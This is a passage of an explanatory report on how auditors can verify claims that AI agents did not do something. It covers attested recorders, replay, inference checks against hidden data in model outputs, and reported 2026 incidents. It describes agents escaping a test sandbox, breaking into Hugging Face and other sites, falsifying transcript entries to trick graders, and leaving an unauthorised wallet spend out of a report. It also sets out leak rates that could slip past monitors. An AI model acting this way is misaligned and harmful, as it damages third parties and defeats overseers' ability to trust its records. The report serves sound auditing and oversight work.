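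3. The processor signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint and the public half of the key. For this it uses a key of its own, which its manufacturer has certified.
4. The auditor checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program.

A log entry with a valid signature under that key must then have come from the published program.

In the disputed run, the operator could put the proxy in an enclave and connect the sandbox only to that proxy. The proxy would forward a request only after an outside party had sent a receipt for that request's log entry, much as in *Airlock*. If someone altered the proxy to forward requests without recording them, its fingerprint would change.

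The proxy's attestation describes the software in its enclave but not the sandbox's other connections. If the sandbox also had a shared folder or a second network card, data could leave that way while the attestation remained valid. The operator can reduce this risk by running the sandbox as a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and having the processor also attest to the virtual machine's settings. The auditor could then check that the sandbox's software sends data only to the proxy.

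The operator could still run a second copy of the agent elsewhere with no recorder. To prevent this, the operator could encrypt the customer table and have an outside service release the key only to a sandbox with the right attestation. This protects only that copy of the table, and the operator probably has others.

Physical attacks published in 2025 weakened some attestation schemes, so an auditor must assume that nobody with access to the machine tampered with it or extracted its keys. If the operator owns the machine, the auditor has to trust the company whose denial is in question. The assumption is easier to accept if a cloud company with no stake in the dispute hosts the machine in its data centre.

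### Protecting a log from its own computer

Operating-system researchers first used trusted hardware for a narrower purpose, to stop intruders who had taken over a computer from altering its log. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) puts the key that signs the log in an enclave, so an intruder who controls the operating system can't copy the key and sign a false log.

An intruder may not need the key to alter the newest log entries if they are still unprotected. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) explains that audit systems protect entries in batches, sometimes tens of seconds late, because sending each one to safe storage immediately would slow the computer too much. It adds a separate audit device that accepts new entries but doesn't let the computer change old ones. The device secures entries for critical events first and can take up to 15 milliseconds to secure the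 others. Even a simple attack can alter an entry in about 5 milliseconds, so later researchers tried to remove the delay.

These designs protect only what the logging software submits. Many known attacks on the Linux kernel leave no trace under widely used logging rules, and an audit device would preserve a log that omits them. The proxy in the disputed run is less exposed to this problem because a request can't leave until the proxy has handled it.

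### A "kernel" that agents report to

In *Right to History* (February 2026), Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. Zhang calls the accompanying software, PunkGo, a kernel, but it runs as an ordinary program on top of the operating system. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission to act on the target and enough budget left, then adds an entry to a Merkle-tree log. PunkGo can also hold a sensitive action until a person approves it.

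The median time per action was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, and the software could handle about 400 actions a second. It would add less than three seconds to the disputed run's 2,000 tool calls.

Zhang defines a complete log as one with an entry for every submitted action that passes the permission check and has enough budget. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions. All 15 permitted actions appeared in the log, but the five forbidden actions left no entry, as Zhang intended. An auditor therefore couldn't use this log to check whether the agent had tried to do something forbidden.

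PunkGo also doesn't confine the agent or run its commands. The agent runs them itself and then reports each result, including fingerprints of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of the report but not whether the output exists. If an agent uploaded a file without reporting it, the log would have no entry for the upload, unless other software forced the agent to go through PunkGo.

Zhang acknowledges these limits and assumes that PunkGo and the hardware are trustworthy. The design also doesn't protect against someone with administrator access, who could stop the program, edit its database and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves enclaves and outside checkpoints for future work. The operator of the disputed run has administrator access, so this log could help the operator investigate its agent but couldn't prove its denial to a customer.

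### Running the same software again

Re-execution checks whether the software could have behaved as the log describes. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applied this to networks of computers with different owners. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of its inputs and outputs, including every message it sends or receives. Any other computer can request the log, feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the software, and compare the outputs with those in the log.

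Suppose a server with ten units of storage lends five to one client and, before getting them back, lends eight to another. The reference copy would have made the second client wait, so the server has broken the rules. Each client sees only a normal reply, but the two signed replies together prove the fault.

*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya et al., 2010) extended the method to a whole virtual machine, so nobody has to modify or even understand the software inside it. The recorder logs each network message and any other input that could change what the software does, such as a clock reading. It also logs the exact point in the program where each unpredictable event arrived. The auditor starts an agreed copy of the machine, supplies the same inputs at the same points, and treats any difference in output as misconduct.

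The auditor can detect a false message without trusting the recorder. Each outgoing message carries a signed fingerprint of the log, and the recipient keeps that fingerprint. If the machine's owner later alters the log, it no longer matches the fingerprints. An unaltered log still contains the false message, which the reference copy won't produce when the auditor replays the log.

### Catching cheats in an online game

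The researchers tried this on Counterstrike, a shooting game in which players often cheat by modifying the software. They examined 26 cheats from internet forums and judged that replay would expose all of them as built. Twenty-two might escape detection if they were built differently. For example, a program that aims the player's gun could be moved to a separate device that imitates a mouse. The other four would be detectable however they were built. One of these gave a player unlimited ammunition, and an unmodified copy of the game cannot keep firing after the ammunition runs out.

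Only four of the 26 cheats were run. Each time, the cheater's log failed replay and the honest players' logs replayed successfully.

Recording slowed the game from 158 to 137 frames per second and produced 148 MB of compressed log per hour. Replaying 1,987 seconds of play took 1,977 seconds. At the same rates, the disputed run would produce about 6 GB and take roughly 40 hours to replay. These are rough estimates, because the log's size depends on the software. With one common setting, the game read the clock constantly while it waited, and its log grew 18 times faster until the researchers slowed the readings. Their recorder could also use only one processor core for each virtual machine, which would seriously limit a busy coding agent.

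An auditor can save time by replaying only some of the segments between saved copies of the machine's state. This works well for detecting repeated misconduct. To support a claim that the agent never did something, the auditor has to replay the whole run, because any skipped segment could contain that action.

### Why replay supports a stronger denial

An action log contains only what someone decided in advance to record. A replay recreates everything the software did, so the auditor can look for actions that nobody logged. Haeberlen and Aditya's team suggest using tools during replay that are too slow for a live system, such as ones that follow data through a program's memory. The auditor could attach a file monitor to a replay of the disputed run. If no program opened the customer table during a faithful replay, none opened it during the original run, even if the operator kept no file log.

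However, a successful replay doesn't mean the agent behaved well. The researchers barred players from installing software during a game because the replay would reinstall any cheat they installed and still match the log. Coding agents often install software. If an installation script had sent the customer table to a file-sharing site, the replay would produce the same transfer, and the auditor would have to notice it among the outputs.

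Replay cannot detect false inputs. *PeerReview* gives the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The operator of the disputed run could similarly replace a model reply containing an upload command with a harmless reply and build the rest of the log from it. The auditor should therefore compare the recorded replies, and the requests that followed them, with the model provider's copies.

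Replay also can't reveal a message that only a dishonest recipient saw. If the operator's recorder secretly sent the table from outside the virtual machine, the log would still replay perfectly, and the site that received the table would have no reason to report it. Haeberlen and colleagues say that detecting some leaks of private data requires a recorder the auditor can trust, and they suggest using attestation to check it. *PeerReview* has the same limit, since it detects only faults that affect an honest computer. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (2017) describes a faster method for web servers that doesn't need a trusted recorder, but only because the auditor already has a record of the requests and responses.

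### Replaying a language model

The auditor can replay the run by giving the harness and its tools the saved web pages and model replies as inputs. They can then repeat all 2,000 tool calls without an internet connection or a model. Asking the agent to repeat its task would not be a replay, because web pages change and the model would probably choose different words and then different actions.

Re-running the model matters only if the auditor needs to know whether the model generated the words in the log. Someone who controlled the provider's server could replace the model's words with others that encode data, as in the earlier example where the wording of eight searches carried one byte of the customer table.

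A model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the sampling software picks one at random, favouring high scores. In a common method, the software generates a random number for each token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed. If the provider records the seed, a verifier can generate the same numbers and work out which token the software should have picked.

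The scores themselves can vary slightly. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the chip and on how many other requests it is processing. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, reports a test in which OpenAI's 4o-mini answered one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. The answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have.

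The verifier therefore gives the model the recorded text and checks, at each position, whether the next recorded token is the expected one. This takes a single pass and is several times faster than generating a new answer.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also check a model's work, but they are still too slow for routine use. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, needs much less computation and compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. According to Rinberg and colleagues, a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and get matching fingerprints. Checking tokens against a seed makes such forgery harder because it tests how the software chose each token.

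### Model weights hidden in ordinary answers

Rinberg and colleagues designed their system to protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They assume an intruder controls the server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's choice of words. An isolated verifier re-checks a random sample of answers and labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous, depending on how well it fits the sampling seed and how highly the model scored it.

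The intruder can avoid detection only by choosing among tokens that the verifier accepts. Counting those tokens at each position gives an upper bound on how much data the intruder can hide, like the bound for the 300 requests. The researchers found that with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, an intruder could hide less than 0.5% of the data that the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

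The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result, meaning the share of legitimate tokens that the verifier wrongly labels dangerous. The rate is below 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract, but 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%, in the list of contributions. In a 500-token answer, a rate of 1% would almost certainly produce at least one false flag, while a rate of 0.01% would do so only about 5% of the time.

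Like the earlier bound, this one does little to protect small secrets. Suppose the 60 free-text searches in the disputed run contain 30,000 tokens in total. At 16 bits per token they could carry 60 kB, and 0.5% of that is 300 bytes, enough for nine 256-bit keys. The bound also applies only to tampering with the server. If the model itself learned to put customer data in its searches, every token would match the seed and pass the check.

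The system also can't show that the log is complete, because it assumes that a trusted logger has already recorded every input, output and seed. It further assumes that data can't leave through timing and that the intruder can't choose the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will sample. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

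### Detecting a slow leak without constant false alarms

A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026), measured how often harmless answers fail an exact check. Across four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed from the expected ones, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference.

They also tested an alarm that goes off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule labels dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had let users of the system decide when to raise an alarm. The alarm went off in at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers. Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce about five false flags per stream, because each stream contained over 50,000 tokens. The alarm also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, because those attacks used tokens that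 the model had scored highly.

Their alternative accumulates evidence over many answers. Harmless differences mostly occur at near-ties, so a difference is more suspicious if the expected token was well ahead. The monitor checks whether each answer contains such a difference, which happens in at most a share q of harmless answers. Its evidence score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by:

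1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, and λ controls how much each answer changes the score. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. For harmless traffic, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating q, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "well ahead".

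The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed can use only near-ties, and detection in that case depended on the model. The monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token from another. Over 250 answers, or about 70,000 tokens, the undetected leak could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys.

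The limit on false alarms holds only if later prompts resemble the ones used to estimate q. The tests used short chat prompts, but a coding agent's prompts grow longer and change as it works. The provider would have to calibrate the monitor on similar coding sessions before anyone could rely on its results for the disputed run.

### What each method could prove in the disputed run

The table covers cases where the operator set up the method before the run and the auditor accepts the method's hardware. For the replay, the virtual machine would have to contain the harness as well as the sandbox.

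| Claim | Attested proxy as the only exit | Full replay from an attested recorder |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never called the email tool | Supported only if tool calls also pass through an attested gateway | Supported if the replay contains no such call |
| The agent sent nothing to a particular file-sharing site | Supported if the log has no such connection | Supported if the replay has no such connection |
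| No bytes left except to the mirror and the search service | Supported if the auditor can also confirm that there was no other exit | Supported for everything inside the virtual machine |
| No protected information left by any route | Only an upper bound on what left | Supported if no program opened the table. Otherwise, an upper bound from what programs read or sent |
| The agent never tried to leak the table | Shows refused requests, but not plans | Recovers deleted scripts, but can't settle intent |

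The proxy adds much less delay. It handles only 312 attempts, so waiting even a tenth of a second for each outside receipt would add about half a minute to the 40 hours. It is probably enough for a company that mainly needs to show where its agents connected.

Replay takes more computing and exposes more private data. The auditor needs the starting copy of the virtual machine, which contains the customer table, and the log of everything that entered the machine, which may include passwords. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend giving such evidence only to people with a legitimate need for it, so a customer who wants to check the denial would probably have to rely on an independent expert to run the replay. Replay is easiest to justify when the agent had no reason to open the table, because it could then support the claim that no protected information left through the agent, which the proxy's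 log alone can't do.

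## What could investigators rule out in the disputed incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI companies' agents entered or probed other organisations' computers, and the owners wanted to know what the agents had not done there. The published accounts rest mainly on ordinary logs, recovered files and web archives, rather than attested recorders or full replays. They include many claims that an agent did not do something, made by the companies that ran the agents, the organisations they targeted, and outsiders with only public data. An auditor can check whether the published evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or is insufficient to decide it.

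### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents trying to cheat on the test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

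The two companies established the connection by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found the same storage account. Because each company kept its own records, their agreement is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The companies' claims about what the agents did not do are much harder to check.

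### "No impact" and "no evidence"

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI states that the activity had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data, product functionality, or availability". One genuine record of an agent altering or taking a customer's file would contradict this claim. OpenAI cites no record to support it. The closest it comes to evidence is describing the test environment as separate from its internal infrastructure.

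The agents broke through that separation. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's list of events, agents took control of a group of machines in its research environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. To support its denial, OpenAI would have to show that none of these secrets gave access to a system with customer data, or that the access logs of all such systems were complete and showed no misuse. OpenAI may have checked both, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings", but OpenAI doesn't say what those findings were. The published evidence is not enough to determine whether the denial is true.

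OpenAI words some other denials more cautiously. On 26 May, agents in a separate research workload used exposed credentials to create a repository and an application on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that it "has no evidence" of a connection with the July intrusion. This describes only what OpenAI found, so it could be true even if the two events were connected.

OpenAI's evidence is that the May activity belonged to an unrelated workload. That makes it less likely that the same agents took part, but OpenAI doesn't define "connected". It also reports that the research model behind the July message board, where agents exchanged notes without permission, had trained while other agents were doing much the same. The two incidents could therefore be connected through training, and records of the two workloads alone couldn't rule that out.

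OpenAI uses similar wording about its own systems. Agents had replaced trusted software in an internal store with their own version, and OpenAI "found no evidence" that another workload fetched or ran the replacement. To check this, an auditor would need the store's download log and a record of what each workload started. OpenAI doesn't name the records it searched. By its own account, agents gained administrator access to the store on 13 July, so they might have been able to alter a log kept only there.

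The statements about two outside companies differ in whether they come from the company that held the records. OpenAI has "not identified evidence" of harm to the storage service, which it calls Organization 1, beyond the use of one customer's account. Organization 1's own logs would be better evidence. The agents had also taken over a sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that its platform and isolation were unharmed. Modal is in a position to know, although it has an obvious interest in the answer.

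A "no evidence" statement can be weak. On 17 July, OpenAI could truthfully have said it had no evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though it held transcripts of the attack. The agents had lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. It found signs of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, after an alert about different activity on its own network. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

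### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) did not settle whether customer data was affected. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on its platform), and had verified that its published packages and container images (ready-made software bundles) were clean.

Hugging Face doesn't explain how it made this check. Comparing the packages with fingerprints stored safely before the intrusion would work even if the agents had deleted every log entry. But Hugging Face needed a record of access to tell whether anyone had copied the packages, because copying a file doesn't change its contents.

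In late July, the company published a detailed timeline. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved agent logs from the Modal sandbox that the agents were using as a base. They then matched the actions in those logs with Hugging Face's own platform logs.

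The sandbox logs show what the agents sent and the platform logs show what arrived, so together they support a much better account than either would alone. But Hugging Face retrieved only "some" of the agent logs and deciphered "most" of the encrypted material, so the count of 17,600 recovered actions is a minimum. Outside investigators later estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack. That is about 25 recovered actions per agent, which seems low for agents that could run for days, although many may have taken part only briefly.

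In the summary, Hugging Face also says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test, and that the only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries. It could be confident of this only if its platform logs captured every read, including reads with stolen credentials. The summary doesn't address whether the logs were this complete or whether the agents could have changed them.

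OpenAI's report allows a partial check. It lists a 16 MB private archive, a 731 MB private file from a user's account, ten protected rows from an evaluation dataset, and rows from other private datasets. These could all belong to the five datasets, but OpenAI gives no total and doesn't name most of the datasets, so a reader can't match the two accounts. The agents also copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Those are company material, so a claim about customer content doesn't cover them.

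The accounts also start at different times. The first action Hugging Face recovered came about six hours before the first time OpenAI records an agent running code in the Modal sandbox. This may be because Hugging Face also counted submissions to the evaluation service that the sandbox hosted. Investigators could resolve the difference by checking each set of original records against the other, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger. If OpenAI's transcripts contained a read that Hugging Face had missed, for example, the claim about five datasets might be wrong.

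Hugging Face's records are independent of OpenAI, so they are good evidence about OpenAI's agents. But a customer who suspects that Hugging Face lost their data cannot settle the question without outside evidence that the platform logs were complete.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three outside researchers examined OpenAI's records on its premises. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then for two more visits in August, for a total of six days.

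OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers agreed to answer seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had cooperated or concealed anything. The agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so the investigation couldn't confirm OpenAI's claim about its customer data.

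The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI provided more data when they asked. The first set of transcripts had only about 285, and the larger set led them to revise their report substantially.

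Investigators can rarely determine from action logs why an agent acted. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but the researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. Copying test data fits both explanations, and only the agents' written reasoning gave the researchers grounds to choose between them.

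To estimate how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of it.

That is enough to describe reliably what most of the agents did, but the remainder could easily include a single act that someone wants to rule out. The sample also came from the board, and OpenAI had chosen most of the transcripts by searching for mentions of the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could have been missing from both sources. The researchers did find agents communicating elsewhere, though they judged this a small minority of the total.

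The researchers also couldn't read everything themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but said they couldn't rule it out. This is a serious weakness for a negative finding, because if a reader skips or misreads the entry that records an action, the result is the same as if the log had no such entry.

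### False entries in the agents' transcripts

The agents had a reason to falsify their records because they wrongly believed a program would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task properly. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that made it look as if an agent had run a different command. The researchers expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their search missed several known cases.

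All the false entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They found no transcript in which an agent had falsified many entries or erased earlier ones, but repeatedly wrote that they could not rule this out. Their main argument against it is that agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages between crude tests and perfect concealment, and the researchers saw none. This argument is reasonable if the agents improved their methods gradually and shared them on the board. It is weaker for the period after 13 July, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems, because the researchers had no transcripts of that activity.

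OpenAI writes that the attempts it observed did not affect "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But METR reports false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and guesses that if OpenAI had used a scoring program, it would have read the same kind of transcript. If OpenAI's statement covers those transcripts, the 96 cases contradict it. However, OpenAI was discussing training and may have meant other runs or other logs. The researchers don't address the difference because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs.

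The researchers also couldn't rule out that agents had materially changed OpenAI's copy of the message board, though they thought it unlikely. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages without success. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held the board. OpenAI dates the agents' first administrator access after the server's rebuild to 13 July, which would have left up to a week for changes.

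Hourly checkpoints of the whole server, held by an outside party, would have let the researchers confirm that messages from before 13 July were still intact, even if nobody at OpenAI had known the board existed.

### How independent was the investigation?

The researchers disclosed that OpenAI set the dates, could remove any non-public information from their report, and suggested changes that led them to edit its structure, emphasis and tone. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly because they had so much text to analyse.

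The researchers also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They wrote that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims. They praised OpenAI for answering questions and providing data beyond the original agreement.

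OpenAI's influence only slightly weakens the researchers' positive findings, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to supply false evidence that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company and that some had falsified their transcripts. The negative findings are more vulnerable because they depend on OpenAI having supplied all the relevant records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But they saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July.

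### An investigation from public archives

In early September, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI had not disclosed this for weeks. In late September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health portal in June. *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that the agent had reached both public and non-public files, and that officials were still investigating what data it had accessed and whether other systems were affected.

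Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), of the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, investigated the wider activity in *Rogue Agents Investigation* without access to OpenAI's or the victims' logs. They spent 48 hours examining public data, including web archives and the public reports of a service that scans websites. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, put the number of targeted sites at 55 between March and 20 September.

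The team found successful requests to several unreleased test versions of websites, including one belonging to Australia's national health statistics agency. As far as the team knew, all the data returned was publicly available. The team also found attempts to obtain configuration files and to make a US Department of Education database return extra records, but no evidence that these attempts succeeded.

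Majid and colleagues found that public information alone made it "impossible to rule out access to sensitive data", because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible. They were careful not to conclude that the agents had failed. A web archive keeps whatever its visitors ask it to save, and it wasn't designed to record every request an agent made. The archived attempts prove that someone tried, but the lack of an archived success is little evidence of failure if successful requests could have left no public trace.

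A public record can also be missing for an innocent reason. In one of the team's examples, an agent posted a message on a wiki asking for health data, and an administrator later deleted the page. The message survived only because someone had kept a copy. It can also be hard to tell from public records who ran an agent, and the operator's records may be the only way to settle it.

A parallel study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), was more reassuring. It found no cases "in these datasets" of agents gaining access to non-public information. The datasets came from a Portuguese web archive and a website scanner, both of which the Asymmetric team had also used. Comparing the two studies therefore provides some check on how each team read the archives, but both would miss any events the archives did not record.

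### OpenAI's response and later findings

OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' behavior while outsiders were publishing these studies. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing review" of agents' internet use during training and evaluation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the company stressed that the Hugging Face incident remained the most serious to date. This is also a negative claim, because it means that nothing worse had happened. OpenAI could support it for the incidents it had found, but not for any that its unfinished review might still uncover.

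On 29 September, OpenAI apologised to Australia for the intrusions and for its late notification. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that the agents had not accessed individuals' medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had earlier said that there were no "broader compromises" of the country's network. The access logs of the health portal and connected systems would be the main evidence for both statements. But if any of those systems kept logs for only 30 or 60 days, the relevant entries would have expired before the government learned of the breaches, almost three months after they happened. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reported that OpenAI told the inquiry in October that its initial responses "fell short".

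Then, on 16 October, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI models asked to look up public data had broken into live systems and taken non-public records. This is consistent with the claim by Cable and colleagues, which covered only their datasets. They were right to limit it, because a broader claim that the agents had taken only public data would have been contradicted about two weeks later.

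Kovacs also described a model that ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report. Anyone who relied on that report would have concluded that the model had not used anyone else's wallet. An action's absence from an agent's own report is almost worthless as evidence that the action did not happen, as the coding sessions studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also suggest.

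### When the target holds the records

Some targets could search their own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did so in October after reports of agents on other sites. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it confirmed that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits to its wikis, so the lack of earlier reports had not been evidence that the agents had stayed away. Willison also quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them. The department can use its own case files to establish whether it processed an application, even if the agents' logs are missing.

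Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes three events from October 2026 in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. During an alignment evaluation involving an outside company, Trajectory Labs, agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch states that "no private data was accessed".

This claim is worded as strongly as OpenAI's denial about customer data, but Epoch is better placed to know. It runs the website, so its records can include requests that the agents' operator never logged, and it has no reason to protect that operator. The owner of files.example in the disputed run would have the same advantage.

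Epoch's server logs can support the denial only for the systems they cover. If private data is also in email accounts or with an outside hosting company, Epoch would need records from there too, especially since the agents had impersonated its staff and someone who gives information to an impostor may leave no trace on the website. The transcripts held by those who ran the evaluation would be a useful second record, because they could reveal attempts that Epoch had not known to look for. Epoch also has an interest in reassuring the people whose data it holds, so those people have more reason for caution than someone who only wants to know whether to blame the operator.

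### Verdicts on the main claims

Each verdict below is what an outsider could conclude from the published evidence. Where a claim says only that someone found no evidence of an event, the verdict is about whether the event happened.

| Claim | Record | Writer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July activity had no impact on OpenAI's customer data | OpenAI cites none | Not stated | Undecidable |
| The May activity had no connection with the Hugging Face intrusion | Records of separate research workloads | OpenAI | Undecidable, partly because OpenAI does not define a connection |
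| No other OpenAI workload ran the substituted software | OpenAI does not name the records it searched | Not stated | Undecidable |
| Tampering did not affect the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see | Agent transcripts | OpenAI | Contradicted if the claim covers the transcripts METR examined, otherwise undecidable |
| Agents accessed only five datasets of customer content at Hugging Face | Platform logs and some of the agents' own logs | Hugging Face and software in the Modal sandbox | Undecidable without evidence that the platform logs were complete |
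| No agent erased earlier transcript entries by 13 July | About 1,300 transcripts, with gaps | OpenAI | Undecidable, though METR thought it unlikely that any had succeeded |
| The archives that Cable and colleagues studied show no access to non-public information | A web archive and a website scanner's reports | Outside services | Supported for those datasets, if the researchers read them correctly |
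| Agents accessed no sensitive data on the sites in Asymmetric's study (a claim its team declined to make) | Public archives and scan reports, with some records erased or inaccessible | Outside services | Undecidable |
| Agents accessed no individual medical records in Australia | The access logs of the health portal and connected systems | The Australian government or its suppliers | Undecidable until an outsider can confirm that the logs are complete |
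| Agents accessed no private data at Epoch AI | Epoch's own records | Epoch and any hosting companies it uses | Supported if the records cover every system with private data, otherwise undecidable |

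## How should courts, regulators and investigators treat a missing entry?

Unlike someone reading about an incident, a judge eventually has to rule for one side. US federal courts have had a written rule about missing entries since 1975, and it applies to an agent's log much as it does to a car rental company's bookings.

### When a missing entry counts as evidence

The car rental example comes from *United States v. De Georgia* (1969), a case about a stolen Hertz Mustang. A witness testified that the company's computer showed no rental of the car after 30 June 1968, but the employees who had entered the rentals did not testify. A federal appeals court considered whether the testimony was hearsay, an out-of-court assertion that courts normally exclude because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The court cited the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who equated a missing entry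 in a regularly kept record with a statement by the record-keeper that nothing had happened. It accepted the testimony under an exception for business records.

Under Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may use a missing entry to prove that something did not happen if the business regularly kept records of such things, unless the other side shows that the record is untrustworthy. According to vLex's *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records*, the rule's drafters thought it reasonable to rely on a gap where an entry would ordinarily appear.

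The log must also meet the conditions for business records in Rule 803(6), which Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence* reproduces. An agent's log can qualify, because the definitions in the U.S. Code (2021) include data compilations and electronically stored information. Together, the two rules raise most of the questions that an auditor would ask about completeness:

| Legal condition | What it means for an agent's log | What it leaves open |
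|---|---|---|
| A source with knowledge supplied the record at or near the time | The proxy writes each entry as it handles the request | The recorder may lose entries under heavy load |
| The business made such records as a regular practice | The operator logs every run in the same way | A regular practice can have regular gaps |
| The business regularly kept records of this kind of event | The log covers the kind of action that the operator denies | A harness may record every tool call but no connections that scripts open |
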